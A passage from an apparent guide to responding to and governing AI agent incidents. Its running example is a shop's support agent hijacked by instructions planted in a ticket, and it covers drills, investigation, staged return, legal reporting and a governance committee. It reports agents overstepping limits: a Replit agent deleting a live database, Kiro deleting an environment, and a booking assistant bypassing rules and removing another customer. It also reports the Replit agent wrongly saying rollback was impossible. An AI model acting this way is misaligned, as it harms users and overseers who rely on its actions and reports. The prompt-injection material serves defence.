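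The filter also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each accepted text needs three model calls in sequence. Screening with a smaller model first cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile texts caught fell to 58.0%. Adding a simple pattern check that uses no model instead raised the overall share caught to 95.0%, but did not reduce the median time. The check caught all 50 texts that the team had disguised with methods such as lookalike letters.

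The live system took 19 to 58 seconds to go from an alert to a proposed action. An agent making one call every three seconds could make 6 to 19 more calls in that time. The team recommends running the system with human approval or a delay. For the shop, that suggests using fixed steps for the first minute and a model, if at all, to propose what comes next. The model should be able to propose only actions that restrict the support agent. People should decide whether to release a session, since an attacker would ask for that.

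### Rehearsing the playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, in which staff talk through an incident, plus technical drills, in which they test containment and measure response times. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests three scenarios for the discussions: a prompt injection, a data disclosure and a compromised connector. Discussion can expose confusion about authority, such as two managers each thinking the other could stop the agent, but a drill is needed to find technical faults, such as a mail service that accepts revoked tokens.

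For a drill, the shop creates two fake customers and a fake order, then sends a ticket from one customer with planted instructions asking for the other's details. The team records when the agent sent the email, when the alert arrived, when the hold took effect, when an analyst opened the case, and when a service last accepted a call from the agent. The last of these times is the measure of containment, because services can keep accepting calls long after a screen shows the agent as "inactive".

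A rehearsal might fail as follows. The SOC sends the ticket at 14:00 and the alert arrives at 14:01. The automatic hold fails because an update to the host changed the command, and the SOAR keeps waiting because nobody set a timeout. An analyst notices at 14:09 and ends the session by hand without first copying its memory, so the planted note is lost. The analyst then opens a second test session to practise a level 3 response, and phones for permission to stop the agent. Duarte is on a train, and the listed deputy left the company in August. At 14:15 the engineer deactivates the agent, and the incident is logged as contained. However, the mail service keeps accepting the agent's token until 14:52, which leaves time for 740 more calls at one every three seconds.

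Each failure has a different remedy. The SOC lead adds the timeout and a daily test of the hold, and Duarte names a new deputy. The engineer routes the agent's mail through a gateway that can reject mail from a deactivated agent. The team should repeat the drill within a few weeks, preferably at night, and also practise releasing a held session, since the alert will usually be false and a customer will be waiting for an answer.

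## Investigating an incident and returning an agent to service

During containment of session 7c1e, the SOC closed the session, copied its trace and required approval for emails to unconfirmed addresses. An investigator must now find out why the agent sent one customer's details to a stranger, and the shop must decide when to lift the approval requirement. This takes seven steps: preserving the evidence, building a timeline, listing every system the agent touched, identifying the cause, reversing the effects, testing the repaired agent and restoring its permissions in stages. Preservation must come first because restarting or updating the agent can overwrite evidence the later steps need.

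### Evidence, timeline and systems touched

The SOAR automatically copies the trace, ticket and memory, but the investigator also needs the session's configuration: version 14 of the standing instructions, the tool definitions the model received, the gateway's rules and the exact model release. The model's name may not identify the release, because a provider can change the model behind a name. If the host logged the provider's request identifiers, the shop can ask the provider to preserve its records of those requests before they expire. The investigator suspends scheduled deletion for related sessions, and records a hash of each file and the name of everyone who handles it, in case an insurer or a court later questions the evidence.

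The timeline combines records from several systems:

| Time | Record from | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:31 | Ticket system | Ticket 90551 arrives from `addr_9f3c` |
| 10:41:36 | Agent host | Session 7c1e starts and reads the ticket |
| 10:41:58 | Order database | The agent's identity reads order 48213 |
| 10:42:09 | Agent host | The agent saves a note to memory |
| 10:42:18 | Agent host | The mail server accepts the agent's email |
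| 10:42:19 | Mail service | The email reaches `addr_9f3c` and nobody else |
| 10:43:02 | SIEM | The alert fires and the hold begins |

The memory note is the most urgent entry. The hold stopped the agent from writing new notes, but other sessions could still read this one. If all sessions share the same memory, about 75 of them could have read the note by 10:53, when the analyst confirmed the incident.

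To list the systems the agent touched, the investigator starts with the trace, which shows the systems the agent called and any task it passed to the courier's agent. The investigator then searches each system's own logs for the agent's identity, which can turn up calls that the host never recorded.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

The agent's own explanation of why it sent the email is weak evidence. The model has no separate record of the computation behind the call. A new session contains nothing from the old one except what the investigator pastes in, so its answer is a guess based on a trace the investigator already has. In the original session, the planted text is still in the input and may include a cover story. The wording of the question can also influence the answer.

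In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Reasoning text that the host logged before the tool call is somewhat better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it can leave out whatever influenced the model. The investigator should use both as leads. For example, if the agent says it checked a customer's address, the account system should have a record of that check.

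### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Running the ticket through the agent again may not reproduce the incident. Models usually choose words partly at random, the provider may have updated the model, and the order, the memory and the tools' results may have changed since. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) lists this difficulty in reproducing incidents among the main ways AI incidents differ from ordinary ones.

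Suppose the planted text succeeds one time in 20. The chance that ten reruns all end harmlessly is

`0.95^10 ≈ 0.60`

so an investigator who stops after ten clean runs will more often than not miss the cause. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the hijacking at least once. The investigator should feed the model the recorded results of its tool calls and connect it to a fake mail server, or a successful rerun will send out the customer's details again.

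Investigators can test whether a suspicious paragraph in a ticket made an agent leak an order by comparing repeated runs with and without the paragraph. If the agent leaks the order in 12 of 200 runs with the paragraph and in none of 200 without it, the paragraph very probably caused the leak. If the leak doesn't recur in any run, the ticket may still have caused it, since the original conditions may be gone.

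### Telling the causes apart

Investigators can narrow down the cause most quickly by comparing the host's records with those of the systems it called. If the mail service logged an email that the host never requested, someone else may have the agent's credentials. If both logged the email but with different recipients, the tool between them changed the recipients. If the records agree, the agent made the call, and investigators have to look for what prompted it.

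| Cause | Evidence that decides it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Calls under the agent's identity that its host didn't make | Revoke the credentials, find the leak, and search for other uses |
| Compromised tool | The request and the result differ, or the tool's code has changed | Remove the tool, change every key it held, and check all agents that used it |
| Hijack | The calls follow instructions planted in text the agent read | Delete the text everywhere, including memory, and limit what such text can trigger |
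| Misuse by a user | An authorised user asked for the harmful action | Deal with the user, and restrict what that role may request |
| Agent exceeded its task | Neither the user nor anything the agent read called for the action | Narrow the permissions, correct the instructions, and add an approval step |

Each row has complications. A call missing from the host's log may only be a lost record, so the investigator checks the sequence numbers before concluding that there was a thief. A compromised tool can also return planted text that hijacks the agent, and the records will still agree. In 7c1e the attacker was formally a user, but treating the case as misuse and blocking that customer would achieve little, because anyone can open another email account.

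The last cause, that the agent acted on its own, is the hardest to establish because the investigator has to rule out any instruction that could have prompted the action. Such an instruction could be in a memory note from last month or in part of an attachment that the log cut off. The investigator should conclude that the agent acted on its own only if the trace is complete, and otherwise record the cause as undetermined.

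An incident also has a trigger and a condition that lets the trigger do damage. In incident 7c1e, the trigger was the ticket, and the condition was that the agent could send any order to any address. Deleting the ticket doesn't stop another attacker from exploiting the same condition.

### Reversing the effects

The shop can exactly undo some of the agent's actions, such as writing a memory note or changing a setting. It can compensate for others, for example by correcting a refund. It can't undo a disclosure, because the attacker has already received the email. It can only warn the customer and limit what the attacker can do with the details, perhaps by adding a check before anyone redirects the parcel.

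Restoring a whole database from backup also undoes legitimate changes. Using the trace to reverse individual actions is slower but leaves other customers' work intact. The agent shouldn't carry out the reversal until the investigator knows the cause, because the agent may still be reading the text that misled it.

A promise to a customer is harder to classify. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting is a UN template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Japan's AI Safety Institute points to an exception, which is that the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it. If an agent offered a customer compensation for a late parcel, the customer could probably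 rely on an offer of £20 but not one of £20,000.

### Testing and staged return

Before restoring the agent's permissions, the shop tests the repaired version on the original ticket and reworded copies of it. If 300 attempts produce no leak, the shop can be about 95% confident that attacks like these succeed less than 1% of the time. This result doesn't cover other kinds of attack. The shop should also run ordinary tickets to check that the fix doesn't make the agent refuse legitimate customers.

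| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies in 5% of sessions, with staff sending them | Staff reject few drafts, and staged attacks fail |
| 2 | Handle all sessions, but email unconfirmed addresses only with approval | A week without an unexplained alert, and staged attacks still fail |
| 3 | Work with its old permissions, minus any it proved not to need | None |

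After the leak in 7c1e, which affected one customer, the agent kept working and is already at stage 2. If the shop had shut it down, it would have had to start from stage 1. Stage 1 covers 500 sessions a day and takes staff about 2.8 hours, at 20 seconds a draft. If one session in 10,000 is a hijacking, a real one would occur in stage 1 only every 20 days on average. A week without one therefore shows very little, so the shop has to stage its own attacks. The governance committee approves the move to stage 3.

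### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The explanation changed several times within a week. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested that an attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals through an engineer's compromised laptop, and didn't mention an AI tool. A day later, investigators had still not established an entry point, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026).

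Binance published a fuller report on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions.

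Blockaid, a blockchain security company, says its system raised an alert less than two minutes after the attackers emptied the first large wallet (FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026)). But Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. The public accounts don't make clear who at Binance first noticed the theft, or whether anyone noticed the misuse of the AI tool in the nine days before it.

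Blockaid also concluded within 11 minutes that a wallet's private key had leaked, while Binance said it had found no evidence of a leak. A stolen key and a hijacked signing service both produce validly signed transactions, so blockchain records alone may not show which occurred. If the key leaked, Binance would have to move its funds to wallets with new keys. If the attackers only misused the signing service, the keys could be safe, but Binance would have to change who can run code on that service.

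The role of the AI tool is just as uncertain. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes a Binance statement that lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. That could mean planted instructions, a stolen login or altered software, each of which has its own row in the table of causes. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step used established methods and needed no AI. Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job hunting to report it. A deployer can reduce that problem by promising in advance not to punish employees for such reports.

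By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, roughly 45% of the total (Constantin), but most of the money is still missing. Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency, can freeze them, but nobody could freeze the stolen ether. Binance covered its users' losses, and its emergency fund held about $500 million in early December, according to Brooks's *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (2026).

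Binance rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). It then restored withdrawals in phases. On 6 November, it aimed to reopen withdrawals for six more tokens a week later, while security checks continued (Smith, 2026, *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*). It also hired three outside firms, including Google's Mandiant, to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

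### The AWS outage

In December 2025, customers in one AWS region in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their spending, for about 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

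Amazon disputed the explanation and blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts are compatible. The role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper is right, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't establish that a person would have. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation that clears the product. It hasn't published a trace, which would show what the engineer asked for, whether the agent proposed the deletion first and whether anyone approved it.

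Amazon restored the service. It says no customers contacted it about the interruption, which suggests that its own staff or monitoring noticed the fault, but it hasn't said who noticed or why recovery took so long. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is sensible under either account of the incident, since a second reviewer can stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it.

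### The gym booking

The Australian case caused much less damage but is a clearer example of an agent exceeding its task. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a notice about the incident on 11 August, a day after ABC News first reported it. The notice classifies the behaviour as specification gaming, meaning achieving a stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

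According to ASD, the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't reverse it. The gym might have been able to reverse it if its system kept old versions of the waiting list. The notice doesn't say whether the gym tried, who noticed the removal, or exactly how the agent got past the booking limit.

In such a case, the user and the gym each hold part of the evidence. The user's trace records what the user asked for, while the gym's log probably records only changes made through a customer's account. To the gym, the agent could look just like a customer cheating on purpose. Whatever the agent's maker changes, the gym must also fix its own system, because a customer's account shouldn't be able to remove someone else from a list. ASD therefore advises users to review and approve agents' actions, and online services to look for weaknesses that agents could exploit.

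### Japan's AI Incident Response System

The Japan AI Safety Institute's framework, the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), extends ordinary incident response to systems like these. Nelson and colleagues' definition of an incident may exclude an over-helpful agent. AI-IRS uses a broader definition that also includes behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk an organisation or society will tolerate. The gym booking would fit more easily under this definition.

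The framework then rates a system on two questions. Observability is how well people can follow the system's state, data flows and grounds for its decisions, and it determines how well they can detect and analyse an incident. Controllability is how precisely they can limit its behaviour, and it determines how well they can contain and recover from one. The combinations look like this for agents at the shop:

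| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | The support agent, with a full trace and a working hold | The same agent, if the mail service ignores revoked tokens |
| **Unobservable** | An agent with an off switch but no trace | An agent nobody has registered |

When an agent's actions leave no trace, responders often can't find the faulty part and have to stop everything, including the parts that work. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends designing agents so that responders can isolate the smallest possible unit, such as one external service, one module or the ability to write to memory. It also recommends a control channel with higher privileges that keeps working when the agent misbehaves.

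Another addition is a continuously updated record of each system's models, data, tools, memory and dependencies. Developers start the record and suppliers share it. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, text planted in a report leads a warehouse agent to ship goods at night. The model's developer finds nothing wrong with the model, the supplier finds only an unexpected command, and the warehouse operator cannot identify the cause. Records from all three companies could show where the command entered.

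The most ambitious part is an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident, choose what to isolate and learn from the result. Like any model that chooses responses, it would have the problem of reading text that attackers wrote. The judge is still a proposal, and the framework reports no tests of it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) says explicitly that it isn't a list of best practices. The smallest-unit rule and the two questions can be used now.

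### Reporting duties

Most of a deployer's duties come from data protection, cybersecurity and securities law. They depend on the harm and the sector, and are usually the same whether or not an agent caused the incident.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless risk is unlikely. Affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | In force |
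| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and online marketplaces | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware. Further reports follow | In force since January 2025 |
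| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Most listed companies | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | In force since December 2023 |
| California breach law | Businesses that hold certain data on residents | Affected people within 30 days of discovery | This deadline applies since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Users of high-risk systems | Tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Originally due in August 2026, subject to the postponement proposed in 2025 |

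The analyst confirmed the leak in the 10:42 email at 10:53 on Tuesday 24 November. If the GDPR applies and the leak could put the customer at risk, the shop has until 10:53 on Friday to notify the regulator. It can send what it knows and add the cause later. California's law probably wouldn't apply, because a name, postal address and order history aren't among the combinations of data it covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches, so a playbook should name the person who checks the current text.

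Other laws require companies that develop models to report incidents. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. A shop that rents a model has none of these duties, and a leaked order wouldn't normally meet the thresholds anyway.

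A deployer can also be subject to the AI Act's rules for providers of high-risk systems. For example, a company that builds its own agent to screen job applicants and puts it into use under its own name is also a provider. It therefore has to report serious incidents to the authorities itself, generally within 15 days, but within ten days if someone dies and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

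## Setting up a committee with authority over the agents

The shop can't restore the support agent's old permissions until its governance committee agrees. A governance committee is a standing group with authority to approve, restrict or withdraw an organisation's agents. The shop needs one because the people who gain from an agent and the people who deal with its mistakes often work in different departments. Duarte's customer service team saves hours when the agent works alone, but if the agent leaks an address, the customer is at risk and the privacy officer has to explain the leak to the regulator.

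### Decisions that need a standing body

Before a new agent starts work, the committee checks that its inventory entry is complete and that someone has tested the procedure for stopping it. The members then decide what the agent may do alone and accept the remaining risk in writing. Attackers hijack about 30 of the support agent's sessions a month, and a detector with 80% recall misses about six of them, so the committee accepts that risk when it approves the agent.

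Exceptions to detection rules, such as the one for the courier's domain, also go to the committee. It authorises automatic containment in advance and decides when a suspended agent may return to service.

Staff can settle smaller matters without a vote. For example, an analyst can release a held session, and Brandt can correct a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions.

### Authority before automation

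Suppose the SOC switches on the automatic hold without asking anyone. A software update then renames a tool, and the SOAR starts holding 20 harmless tickets an hour. The head of sales phones the SOC lead and demands that it stop. The SOC lead can't point to any agreement by the shop to accept such delays, so the SOC probably turns the hold off and leaves it off.

The settings also depend on business judgements, such as the $2 the shop assigned to a delayed ticket in its earlier calculation. An engineer can do the arithmetic, but someone responsible for both customers and revenue should choose the figures. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore puts roles, authorities and decision thresholds in the preparation phase of its incident plan.

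The committee could authorise the automatic hold by allowing the SOAR to block a session's outgoing calls when version 3 of the rule raises an alert, for at most 20 sessions an hour. The authorisation would end after six months, or sooner if the SOC changes the rule, because the committee accepted only the false alarms of version 3.

### Setting autonomy action by action

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide what to do within that range. A single autonomy grade tends to mix the two. For example, a research agent might plan all its own work but be unable to change anything, while a payment agent might follow a fixed script but be able to empty an account.

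The framework describes four levels of human involvement. The right-hand column applies them to the support agent:

| Level | What people do | Support agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approve every action | Refunds, during a trial |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approve significant steps, and take over at any time | Disputes about lost parcels |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approve only critical steps | Emails to unconfirmed addresses |
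| Agent operates, human observes | Check afterwards | Order queries, and emails to confirmed addresses |

One agent can therefore work at all four levels. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company whose case appears in the framework, did something similar with an agent that handles IT requests. The company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

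The question about realistic review is worth copying, because without it a committee can easily require approvals that nobody has time to give properly. Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days, which shows that the scheme is workable. The case study includes no error rates, so it provides little evidence about how safe the scheme is.

### Membership, conflicts and emergency powers

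The voting members need to cover the service, its security, its cost and the law. At the shop these are the chief operating officer, the SOC lead, the head of engineering, the finance director and the head of legal. The privacy officer advises but doesn't vote. If that person is the shop's data protection officer under the GDPR, a vote on how the shop uses personal data could conflict with the duty to check that use independently.

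Duarte presents requests about the support agent and leaves before the vote. The head of engineering should do the same if they told Brandt to build the agent. The SOC lead has a less obvious conflict of interest because the monthly report measures the SOC's own work, so someone from finance or internal audit should recalculate a few of the report's figures from the original records.

Emergency powers should make it easier to restrict an agent than to restore it. One named person can stop the support agent at three in the morning, but returning it to service requires a committee decision. In the week before Christmas, waiting for a meeting could leave thousands of tickets unanswered, so the charter below lets two members restore part of the service for a few days.

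1. The committee may approve, restrict or withdraw any AI agent that works on the shop's systems or for its customers. It reports to the chief executive.
2. The chief operating officer chairs. The SOC lead, head of engineering, finance director and head of legal also vote. Each member names a deputy.
3. Three voters make a quorum, including the SOC lead or deputy.
4. Anyone who owns or built an agent, or whose pay depends on it, leaves before the vote, and a deputy without the same conflict may take the seat.
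5. Each approval names an owner, a level of autonomy for every action and an end date. The approval lapses on that date unless the committee renews it.
6. People named in a playbook may restrict or stop an agent at any time. The committee reviews every full stop within three working days, and the agent stays stopped until then.
7. The chair and SOC lead may together restore part of a service for up to five working days. Otherwise only the committee may return an agent to service or add permissions.
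8. The chief executive decides on any risk that could cost over $100,000 or expose over 1,000 customers, and on any decision the SOC lead disputes in writing.
9. The committee meets monthly and shows its decisions to all staff.

The charter has little effect unless the committee's decisions control the agent's credentials. The identity administrator should refuse to add a permission without a decision number. The support agent's log lines already include a grant ID, G-031, which can refer to that decision. An investigator can then find out who approved an action and on what evidence.

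The Coalition for Secure AI's sample responsibility matrix covers declaring an incident, investigating it, taking a model offline, communicating with outsiders and writing the final report. It has no row for approving an agent or returning one to service, although the same framework recommends leadership approval at key stages of recovery. A second matrix, for SOC playbooks, makes product managers accountable for defining severity. At the shop, Duarte would then decide how serious a failure of Duarte's own agent was. The adapted table gives that decision to the SOC lead:

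| Decision | Who decides | Who acts | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an agent or add a permission | Committee | Engineer | Owner, SOC, privacy officer |
| Accept a remaining risk | Committee, or chief executive above the limit | Owner | Legal, finance |
| Grant an exception | Committee | SOC | Owner, privacy officer |
| Authorise an automatic response | Committee | SOC | Owner, engineer |
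| Declare an incident and set its level | SOC lead | Analyst on call | Owner |
| Stop the whole agent | Duarte or deputy, or the SOC lead after ten minutes without an answer | Engineer on call | Legal, if time allows |
| Notify customers or a regulator | Head of legal | Communications team, privacy officer | SOC lead, owner |
| Return an agent to service | Committee | Engineer | Owner, investigator |

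The committee has no such powers over the courier's agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that a deployer can control a system of agents only while it governs all of them. When several organisations connect their agents, each depends on the rules they have agreed on. On the open internet there may be no common authority. The shop's committee can decide whether the support agent may deal with the courier's and insist on contract terms about logs and incident notices, but it can't order the courier to stop anything.

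### What the published frameworks require

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in policy, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. In one example, a payment goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents have each made part of the decision, and fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused the error. A deployer therefore has to decide beforehand who answers for the result.

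The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes and changes to its privileges, as well as its inputs and outputs. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Any request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

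The agencies advise ranking actions by likelihood, impact and how easily staff can undo them, and keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can restore one that worked. Until standards mature, they put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance do.

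The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the support agent, which handles names and home addresses. Singapore's framework is more permissive because it lets an organisation judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It also gives more space to keeping human approval effective. IMDA launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies.

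ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities. The organisation must also assess risks, carry out internal audits and review the results at planned intervals. An outside auditor can certify that it does this, but a certificate doesn't show that a particular agent is safe. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Its most useful line for the shop calls for assigning responsibility for deactivating systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use.

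Both documents were written before most companies had agents, and neither sets out levels of agent autonomy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision of the NIST framework. Deployers should check for newer editions before they put either document into a contract.

EU law goes further for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer therefore has to name individuals and can't rely on a committee alone. If a deployer has reason to think normal use of the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

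The postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). Deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review). An agent that refunds customers for late parcels would normally fall outside Annex III.

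| Document | Version or date | Status | Most useful part for a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | 1 May 2026 | Advice | Operators choose which actions need approval |
| Singapore's framework | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Advice | Levels of human involvement, and checks on approvers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification | Assigned authorities, audits and management reviews |
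| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Voluntary | Responsibility for switching systems off |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law for high-risk systems | Named overseers and a duty to suspend |

An organisation can give these five powers to an existing risk committee or, in a small company, to two directors, without setting up a new committee.

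### A request to issue refunds

In February 2027 the support agent is back at full service, and Duarte asks the committee to let it issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. Staff now approve about 300 refunds a day, spending two minutes on each. For four weeks in January, the agent drafted a decision on every refund. Staff made their own decision before they saw the draft, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it.

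In the invented results below, a draft counts as wrong if the agent would have paid a refund that staff refused. Staff time costs $25 an hour.

| Refund | Number a day | Average | Wrong drafts | Staff cost saved a day | Wrong refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 240 | $25 | 1% | $200 | $60 |
| $50.01 to $200 | 48 | $100 | 2% | $40 | $96 |
| $200.01 to $500 | 12 | $325 | 3% | $10 | $117 |

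The full request would save $250 a day and lose $273. A limit of $50 would save $200 and lose $60, because most refunds are small. The 3% in the last row comes from 10 wrong drafts out of 336, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.4%. Even at that rate, the agent would lose about $55 a day on those refunds and save $10 of staff time.

These figures leave out attackers, who would have a new reason to try. If an attacker found wording that got the agent to issue refunds, and sent one ticket a minute for 12 hours overnight, the 720 refunds of $500 would cost $360,000. A $50 limit per refund would reduce the loss to $36,000, which is still too much, so the committee also wants a daily cap. IMDA advises putting such limits in the surrounding system instead of the agent's instructions. Here the payment service enforces them, so text planted in a ticket can't change them.

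Reversibility is harder, since the shop can't easily recover a refund once it has paid it. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere gives an example in which only payments above a preset amount need it. The committee therefore delays each refund payment by 24 hours. Customers are used to waiting days for a card refund, and the delay gives the SOC time to cancel a bad one.

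```
DECISION 2027-006                        11 February 2027
Request      Refunds up to $500 without approval
Owner        H. Duarte (presented, did not vote)
Decision     Allow up to $50 per order. Refuse the rest.
Evidence     8,400 drafts; 300 staged attacks, none paid
Conditions   Pay only to the original payment method
             One automatic refund per customer in 30 days
             Total of $9,000 a day, then staff decide
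             Hold every payment for 24 hours
             Send every refusal to staff
Checks       Staff review 200 refunds a week, chosen at random
Suspend if   7 or more of the 200 are wrong, or
             the shop pays a refund in a hijacked session
Accept       About $60 a day in wrong refunds, and
             up to $9,000 in one day from an attack
Ends         12 April 2027, unless the committee renews it
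```

The agent stops saving money when about 3.3% of its small refunds are wrong, or nearly seven in a sample of 200. If the true error rate stays at 1%, chance alone would produce seven or more errors in the sample in fewer than one week in 200. The reviews take almost seven of the 56 staff hours that the agent saves each week. The April review matters because many of January's refunds were for unwanted Christmas presents, and spring may look different.

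If Duarte asks again for a higher limit, the committee will want evidence from the $50 refunds and a larger sample of expensive ones. It should also look at how staff approve the refunds that still reach them. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. An override rate near zero could mean the agent is excellent or staff no longer read the requests. The shop can tell the difference by slipping in a few plainly wrong requests.

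### The monthly report

The committee needs a short report that shows whether the shop can still see and stop its agents. Here is an example for one month:

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the inventory | 17 of 18 found | It leaves out agents that no search found |
| Agents with complete logs | 15 of 17 | An agent with three sessions a day counts as much as the support agent |
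| Median time to detect | 1 minute | It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed |
| Median time to contain | 4 minutes | It improves if staff record containment before the agent's last call |
| False alerts per analyst | 100 | It falls if the shop hires another analyst, or if the SOC raises the threshold and misses more attacks |
| Overdue exceptions | 3 of 12 | It falls to zero if someone renews them all unread |

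The inventory figure can get worse because the shop has searched better. Two separate searches give a rough idea of how many agents are still missing. Suppose the identity provider's records reveal 15 agents, gateway traffic reveals 12, and nine appear in both. Together the searches found 18. If they were independent, the first search found about nine in every 12 agents, so the total would be

`15 × 12 / 9 = 20`

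and the inventory would cover 17 of 20 agents, or 85%, instead of 94%. In practice both searches miss the same kinds of agent, such as one on a clerk's laptop at home, so the true total is probably higher.

Average detection times can also mislead. If the SOC detected 23 hijackings after one minute each and learned of another after 60 days, the median would be one minute and the mean two and a half days. The report should give the median and describe the slowest case separately. It should also include the share of staged attacks that the SOC caught, because a detector that never raises an alert would have no false alerts and no slow detections.

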